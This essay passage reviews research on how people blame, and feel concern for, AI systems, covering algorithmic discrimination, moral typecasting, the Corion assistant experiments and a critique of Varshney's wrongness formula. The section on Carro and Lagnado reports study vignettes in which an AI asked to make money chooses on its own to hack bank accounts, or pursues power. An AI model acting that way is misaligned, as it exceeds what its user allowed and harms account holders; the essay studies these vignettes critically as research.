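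Even if the preference is real, it doesn't contradict the aversion that Bigman and Gray found, because giving advice is different from making a decision. In one of their studies, 100 people chose who should decide about the child's operation. Only 4 chose the computer alone, while 32 chose the doctor alone and 64 chose the doctor with the computer's advice. Someone who reads GPT-4o's advice can still ignore it. In the theory's terms, the adviser does nothing to the patient, so the human who acts on the advice remains the agent. The two studies also differ in stakes and date, and most people in 2018 had never used a capable chatbot. It would be better to ask the people who preferred GPT-4o's advice whether they would let it make the decision.

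### When an algorithm discriminates

Companies already let software make or shape decisions about people, and some of it discriminates. Amazon developed a hiring algorithm that marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, used a fictional version of this case in several of their eight studies. Participants read that a technology company hired almost no women because either an algorithm or a human resources specialist had rated female applicants lower.

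In the main comparison, with about 800 participants, outrage at discrimination against women averaged 61 out of 100 when the algorithm was responsible and 73 when the specialist was. Participants also saw less prejudice behind the algorithm's ratings (59 against 75) and less intention (54 against 75). The difference in perceived prejudice statistically accounted for the difference in outrage, even after the researchers controlled for perceived intention. People's outrage therefore seems to depend on why they think an agent discriminated, as well as on whether they think it acted on purpose.

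The result fell just short of statistical significance in the initial sample of 240, and the researchers then recruited more people. That would be a reason for doubt if the result stood alone, but they found it again for race and age discrimination and in a British sample of about 1,500. A separate Chinese team (Xu, Yu and Peng, 2022) reports a parallel result for punishment in *Algorithmic discrimination causes less desire for moral punishment than human discrimination*. Ignorance about AI doesn't seem to be the cause, since among employees of Norwegian technology companies, the gap was larger for those who said they knew more about AI.

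Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested their explanation, that perceived prejudice drives outrage, by changing how prejudiced the algorithm seemed. When they said its programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly, outrage rose to the same level as for a human. When the programmers came from a company founded and run by women, outrage fell. These results fit the explanation, but participants may have been angry at the sexist company rather than the algorithm. In another study, the researchers described the algorithm as forming tastes and opinions like a person. Participants then saw more prejudice in it but felt no more outrage, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation.

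Using an algorithm gives a company only limited protection from blame. Before hearing about any discrimination, participants were angrier at a company that screened applicants by algorithm than at one that used a human screener. News of discrimination then increased their anger less at the company using the algorithm, so they ended up about equally angry at both. In a different study, participants were less likely to find a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm favored women than when a person did.

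### Where the blame goes

In *Holding Robots Responsible*, Bigman and colleagues warned that companies and governments could deflect blame onto their machines. They argued that responsibility is often zero-sum, so the more people blame a robot, the less they will blame whoever built or deployed it.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, examined how people divide blame along such a chain. British and American participants read about a human and an AI system whose combined actions led to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated blame from 0 to 100. The researchers varied who chose the goal and who chose the means. In some versions, the user ordered the AI to hack the accounts (misuse). In others, the user only asked it to make money, and it chose hacking by itself (misalignment). Other versions swapped the roles, so that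 the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking.

| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders hacking, AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders hacking, human carries it out | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 94 | 25 |

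When the AI hacked on a human user's orders, people put most of the blame on the user. When the AI chose to hack by itself, they blamed it more than they blamed the user. Both results fit the theory, because people see whoever seems to have formed the harmful intention as the agent. They also treated humans as fuller agents than machines. Humans got a blame score of 87 both for ordering a crime and for obeying such an order, while the AI got 57 for giving the order and 47 for obeying it.

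Other results fit less well. An AI that chose its own goal, in pursuit of power, got no more blame than one that chose only the means, although it showed much more independence. Participants still rated the user's blame at 49 in that version, even though the user had neither set the goal nor suggested the crime. An AI that merely followed orders got almost half the maximum blame, a lot for something that supposedly lacks intentions of its own. Carro and Lagnado didn't measure how much mind participants saw in the AI, so their results show the effect of its described autonomy, and perceived intention is only a plausible explanation.

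The researchers then added the company that developed the AI to the scenario. In one version, the developer knew from its own tests that the system could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, it skipped the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the losses in both. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user, to the user's benefit, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. This is good evidence against a simple zero-sum account, because participants held the developer responsible even though the AI was involved.

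The user again received less blame when the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. The theory can explain why people look for a culprit, but it does little to predict how they will divide blame among a user, a developer and two pieces of software.

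### Different blame for the same choice

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016), in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found signs that people can rank acts by blame in a different order when a robot performs them than when a human does. Seeing less agency in robots would not explain this by itself, because it would reduce the blame for every act but leave the order the same. Participants read about a runaway train in a coal mine that is about to kill four miners. A repairman or a repair robot can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner instead.

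In the first experiment, with 633 people, participants blamed the repairman more for diverting the train (48 out of 100) than for letting it continue (28). They blamed a mechanical-looking robot less for diverting the train (24) than for doing nothing (31). When the illustration showed a humanoid robot, the pattern resembled the one for the repairman, although the text of the story was identical.

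The effect is fragile. It disappeared when the wording drew attention to the single miner, and it did not appear in a second experiment with 941 people. In a third, with 423 people and a slightly different story, participants again blamed the human far more for acting than for standing by, and blamed the mechanical robot slightly more for standing by. With pictures, however, this contrast fell just short of statistical significance. Between a quarter and a third of participants in the three experiments rejected the idea of blaming an artificial agent.

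If the reversal is real, perceived harm can't explain it, because the choice and the miners who die are the same in both stories. Malle and colleagues suggest that people see a mechanical robot as a cold calculator and expect it to save the larger number. Schein and Gray could accommodate this, since their 2018 account includes norm violation as well as harm, and people may hold robots to a different norm. But then the norm, rather than the harm or the victim, would explain why people blame the repairman for diverting the train and the robot for letting it run.

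## Machines as victims: perceived feeling and the pull of a single role

People can also see a machine as the victim of harm, but the theory of dyadic morality suggests that they rarely will, partly because they perceive so little feeling in machines. Gray and the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed another obstacle, which they call moral typecasting. The more people see someone as a doer of good or evil, the less they see that person as able to suffer, and vice versa.

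### One role at a time

In *Moral Typecasting*, Gray and Wegner (2009) start from the two roles in a moral event. A theft needs a thief and an owner, and one person can't easily be both. Gray and Wegner think people keep seeing someone in the same role after the event. Someone they know as a villain or a hero seems less sensitive to pain in general, and someone they know as a victim seems less capable of doing wrong.

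In one of their experiments, 69 people saw pictures of Sam and Roger, each of whom was either 5 or 25 years old. Sam pushes a tray of glasses off a table, and a shard cuts Roger's leg. Participants rated the young Sam as less responsible than the adult Sam (t = 3.32) and his behavior as less intentional (t = 2.20). They also thought the young Roger felt more pain than the adult Roger (t = 3.49). The t value is the size of a difference relative to the noise in the data, and in a sample of this size a value above about 2 is statistically significant.

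These results fit typecasting, but another explanation is possible. Participants judged Sam only as a culprit and Roger only as a victim, so they may simply have believed that children understand less than adults and also hurt more easily, without one impression reducing the other. The best-known replication has the same limitation. In 2018, a large project called Many Labs 2 repeated part of the work and found a slightly larger effect than the original (0.95 standard deviations against 0.80), according to *Moral typecasting*, an entry in FORRT's catalog of replications. But the replication tested only whether people hold an adult who harms a baby more responsible than a baby who harms an adult.

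Other, more relevant studies in the 2009 article found that participants were more willing to inflict pain on people who had done good than on people who had done nothing, which beliefs about children can't explain. Still, Xiao's *A Registered Replication Report of Moral Typecasting Effect*, a plan for a fuller replication, criticizes the original studies for small samples and for relying on single questions. *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* reports six studies that contradict part of the idea. Participants saw less agency in people who did harm, although typecasting predicts they would see more, and this lower perceived agency helped explain why they gave wrongdoers less moral standing.

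In a 2022 Sentience Institute interview, *Kurt Gray on human-robot interaction and mind perception*, Gray called typecasting "a pretty powerful tendency" but not a physical law. He said people can see themselves and those close to them in both roles. The evidence supports a tendency, but its strength is uncertain.

Typecasting implies that people will care less about AI's welfare as it becomes more capable and autonomous. Suppose a company gives its assistant more freedom to plan and act. People would see more agency in the assistant and so think of it as a doer. They would then see it as less able to suffer and find it less wrong to mistreat it.

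The prediction depends on an extra assumption, because Gray and Wegner distinguish the capacity to do right or wrong from general competence. A navigation system can work very well without seeming good or evil. They also allow perceived agency and experience to rise together. On a chart with agency and experience as perpendicular axes, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one axis for how much mind a being has overall and another for whether that mind leans toward agency or experience. People impressed by a machine may simply attribute more mind to it overall. This flexibility makes typecasting more plausible but harder to refute, since almost any pair of ratings fits somewhere on the rotated axes.

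### An assistant that chooses and an assistant that feels

Stories about AI usually combine independence with feeling, so it is hard to tell which one people are reacting to. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* separates the two in four experiments with 2,702 American adults. Participants read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant". The autonomous Corion switches itself on when a cool breeze enters the room, abandons its calculations and decides to read about wind. The sentient Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze and stays content for a long time. Other versions lack these abilities. Every participant then read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped working.

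In the experiment that varied only autonomy, with 254 people, participants rated the autonomous Corion's capacity to feel about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale, although typecasting would predict a lower rating. They also agreed more strongly that robots and AI systems deserve respect and fair treatment, by a little over half a point on a seven-point scale. Conversely, in the experiment that varied only sentience, participants rated the sentient Corion about 37 points more autonomous.

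People who read about one capacity may have assumed the other, so the researchers ran two more experiments in which they told participants about both. Autonomy still made Corion seem more sentient, but the effect was now small. In the larger experiment, with 1,451 people, moral concern was lowest when Corion had neither capacity. Concern was not clearly higher when it had both than when it had one, but the researchers reported no loss of concern when a feeling assistant was also autonomous.

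The simple prediction therefore fails. Exploratory analyses suggested that autonomy raised moral concern because it made Corion seem more able to feel. This supports the theory's claim that people extend moral concern to beings they think can feel, but counts against a trade-off between the two roles.

The experiments do not rule out a narrower form of typecasting. The autonomous Corion read about wind, which is neither good nor evil, so it was not much of a moral agent, and the story about overtime had already made it a victim. A harder test would be to have Corion cheat or rescue a customer and then ask people how much it minds the overtime. The article also cites earlier research in which autonomy led people to see less capacity for pain and pleasure in AI.

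Autonomy also made AI seem more threatening. It increased the harm people expected from AI in all three experiments that varied it. In the one that varied only autonomy, the increase was about half a point out of seven. Sentience increased expected harm in only one of three experiments. In the 2022 interview, Gray described unpublished work from his lab suggesting that people fear that robots with feelings will resent their treatment and rise up. The Corion results suggest that people worry more consistently about a machine's autonomy than about its feelings. Neither autonomy nor sentience consistently changed support for banning advanced AI.

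### Sympathy for an alien mind

Corion is fictional, and the experimenters told people what it could feel. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey measures Americans' views of sentient AI more directly. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report that in 2023, 71 percent agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, while 38 percent supported giving it legal rights. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) describes a later wave from the end of 2024, with a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults. Of these, 66 percent supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58 percent in 2021. Only 17 percent thought that sentient AI already existed, and 38 percent were unsure.

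Some people may support a ban because they want to prevent machines from suffering, and others because they fear machines, so support doesn't necessarily mean that people care little about AI. The questions about respect and rights assume that the AI is sentient, so the answers show what people think they would owe such a machine but not what would convince them that a machine can feel.

Pauketat and her colleagues also gave the 2024 survey to 1,510 people on Prolific, the platform used to recruit participants for the Corion experiments. These respondents showed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it than the other respondents did. The wider public may therefore rate Corion differently on average. The comparisons between versions are more trustworthy because the researchers assigned participants to versions at random.

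*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* reports another experiment, in which 46 people recruited at places such as fairs and a museum chatted for 15 minutes with Jackie, a real companion chatbot built on the Replika app. Beforehand, half read that Jackie had a deep mind and emotions, and half read that it was a program with neither. The first group found it slightly easier to imagine feeling in sync with Jackie, but no easier to imagine that it could inspire or improve them.

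Before the chat, participants who saw more agency in AI also tended to see more experience in it, with a correlation of 0.475. A strict trade-off between the two would produce a negative correlation, but the positive one may only reflect that some people see more mind in machines than others do. Talking to Jackie didn't seem to persuade participants that it could feel, since ratings of experience averaged 2.3 out of 7 both for AI in general beforehand and for Jackie afterwards. The sample is very small, and participants' descriptions of Jackie didn't differ between the groups, so the introductions may not have had much effect. The study also measured companionship, and people may enjoy a chatbot's company without thinking that anyone could wrong it.

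Gray has suggested another reason why people may withhold sympathy from AI. When an interviewer asked whether imagining an AI's perspective could reduce prejudice against it, he replied that this could make people "less sympathetic", because they would be thinking about circuit boards and algorithms. He said that viewers who feel sorry for a robot child in a film are really sympathizing with a child. He compared the problem to imagining life as a bat, which is at least a mammal, yet most people picture themselves in a bat costume.

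This explanation differs from typecasting in that people lose sympathy for the machine because it is strange, however capable it is. The Corion experiments can't test it, because pleasure in a cool breeze is a very human feeling. Gray also said that in everyday life a convincing appearance of feeling would be enough for most people. The two remarks are compatible if people respond to a face or a voice until something reminds them of the machinery. In 2022 he was skeptical of granting AI rights, but he could imagine a system sophisticated enough to deserve some.

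### A formula for wrongness

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, has tried to turn the theory into something a computer can calculate. Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, proposes that a language model should read a description of an event, identify the agent, the patient and the harm, and rate each. A formula then gives the perceived wrongness, W:

W = k(A × P × H)^α

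A is the agent's intentionality, P is the patient's vulnerability, and H is the causality of the harm, or how strongly the act causes damage. The weight k depends on the kind of act and is high for breaking a sacred taboo. The exponent α is a community's sensitivity, and values below 1 mean its people are rather numb to outrage. The three cases below set k and α to 1 and use made-up ratings between 0 and 1.

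| Case | A | P | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man kicks a dog on purpose | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| A man smashes a rock on purpose | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| A man shoots at a sleeping neighbor and misses | 1 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The formula gives sensible results for the dog and the rock. A rock can't suffer, so P is zero, which makes the wrongness zero however hard the man hits it. But the formula is absurd when applied to the failed murder. Varshney writes that people judge a failed murder more severely than an accidental killing, yet the formula puts both at or near zero, the accident because A is zero and the murder attempt because H is zero.

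Adjusting the weights doesn't help much. Lowering α to 0.1 would raise the score for the failed murder to 0.67, but it would also raise the score for a trivial slight from 0.01 to 0.63, in a community that is supposed to be numb to outrage. A better fix would let H include the damage the agent attempted. Actual damage would still have to add to the judgment, since people punish a murderer who succeeds more than one who fails.

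Varshney's version of typecasting causes another problem. He writes it as A ∝ 1/P, so that perceived intentionality falls as perceived vulnerability rises. This describes one being, whereas A and P in the formula belong to two, such as the man and the dog. If a programmer missed the difference and replaced A with c/P, where c is a constant, the P's would cancel out:

W = k((c/P) × P × H)^α = k(cH)^α

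The victim's vulnerability would no longer matter, and kicking a dog would be as wrong as kicking a rock. The variables need labels to show whose agency and whose vulnerability they measure. Even with labels, the rule conflicts with the Corion experiments, in which autonomy made the assistant seem more able to feel.

Varshney says he is only putting an existing theory into mathematical form, and he presents no evidence for it. He doesn't estimate k or α from data, or check whether multiplying the ratings predicts people's judgments better than adding them. Researchers could do both by collecting ratings of a few hundred acts, including failed attempts.

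### The "ultimate villain"

Varshney argues that people see AI systems as highly intentional and almost incapable of suffering, which makes AI the "ultimate villain" in the moral template. The surveys support the claim about suffering, but participants in the 2025 survey described earlier saw far less agency in AI systems than in an adult human. By Varshney's own formula, the human would be the greater villain. People also feel less outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. Autonomy does make AI seem more threatening, which partly supports Varshney's idea, but people can see a machine as threatening without necessarily seeing it as wicked.

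Some of his practical proposals don't depend on this premise. He wants developers to define safety by who could suffer, instead of adding to lists of forbidden topics such as explosives and malware. A system that checks who might get hurt could recognize a danger that isn't on any list. This is the most useful of his ideas, but people disagree about who is vulnerable, as the turkey farmers did. Varshney proposes measuring perceptions within each community, because an average of very different cultures wouldn't describe any of them. But a system built this way would protect only the victims that its community already notices.

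It could also copy people's failings. Varshney divides the vulnerability of a group by the number of its members, to reflect how people feel less sympathy for each victim as the number of victims grows. That may describe people correctly, but it would be a bad safety rule. The formula's treatment of failed attempts would be a bad rule too, because a system that tried to empty a bank account and failed would count as having done almost nothing wrong.

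Varshney also recommends naming one human who is accountable for an AI system. He argues that people look for a person to blame because they can't meaningfully punish software, and that when blame is spread over a large group, no one in particular is held responsible. A named person would give victims someone to turn to, but might satisfy the public's search for a culprit without being the one at fault. The arrangement would be fair only if that person had the authority to change the system or shut it down, and it shouldn't excuse others who made the harmful decisions.

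Finally, he suggests that companies attribute failures to the system's limits, describing those limits in advance and, after an accident, apologizing and showing how the limits led to the harm. In his notation, this is the intervention do(A = 0), which sets perceived intention to zero. The formula then gives zero wrongness, however badly someone was hurt.

Varshney's own account of moral judgment gives a reason to doubt that this would work. He cites the Knobe effect, which appears when people judge a chief executive who starts a profitable program without caring about the environment. If the program harms the environment, people say he harmed it intentionally, but if the program helps, they say he didn't intend to help. Varshney concludes that people treat suffering as evidence of intention even when told otherwise, and that asking them to assume A = 0 doesn't override the effect. People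 would resist a company's apology for the same reason.

If the message did work, it would do so whether or not it was accurate. A chatbot may well have intended no harm, but the company that released it made its own choices. In the bank-hacking story, the developer that knowingly released a dangerous system could truthfully blame the system's limits without mentioning its own decision to release it.
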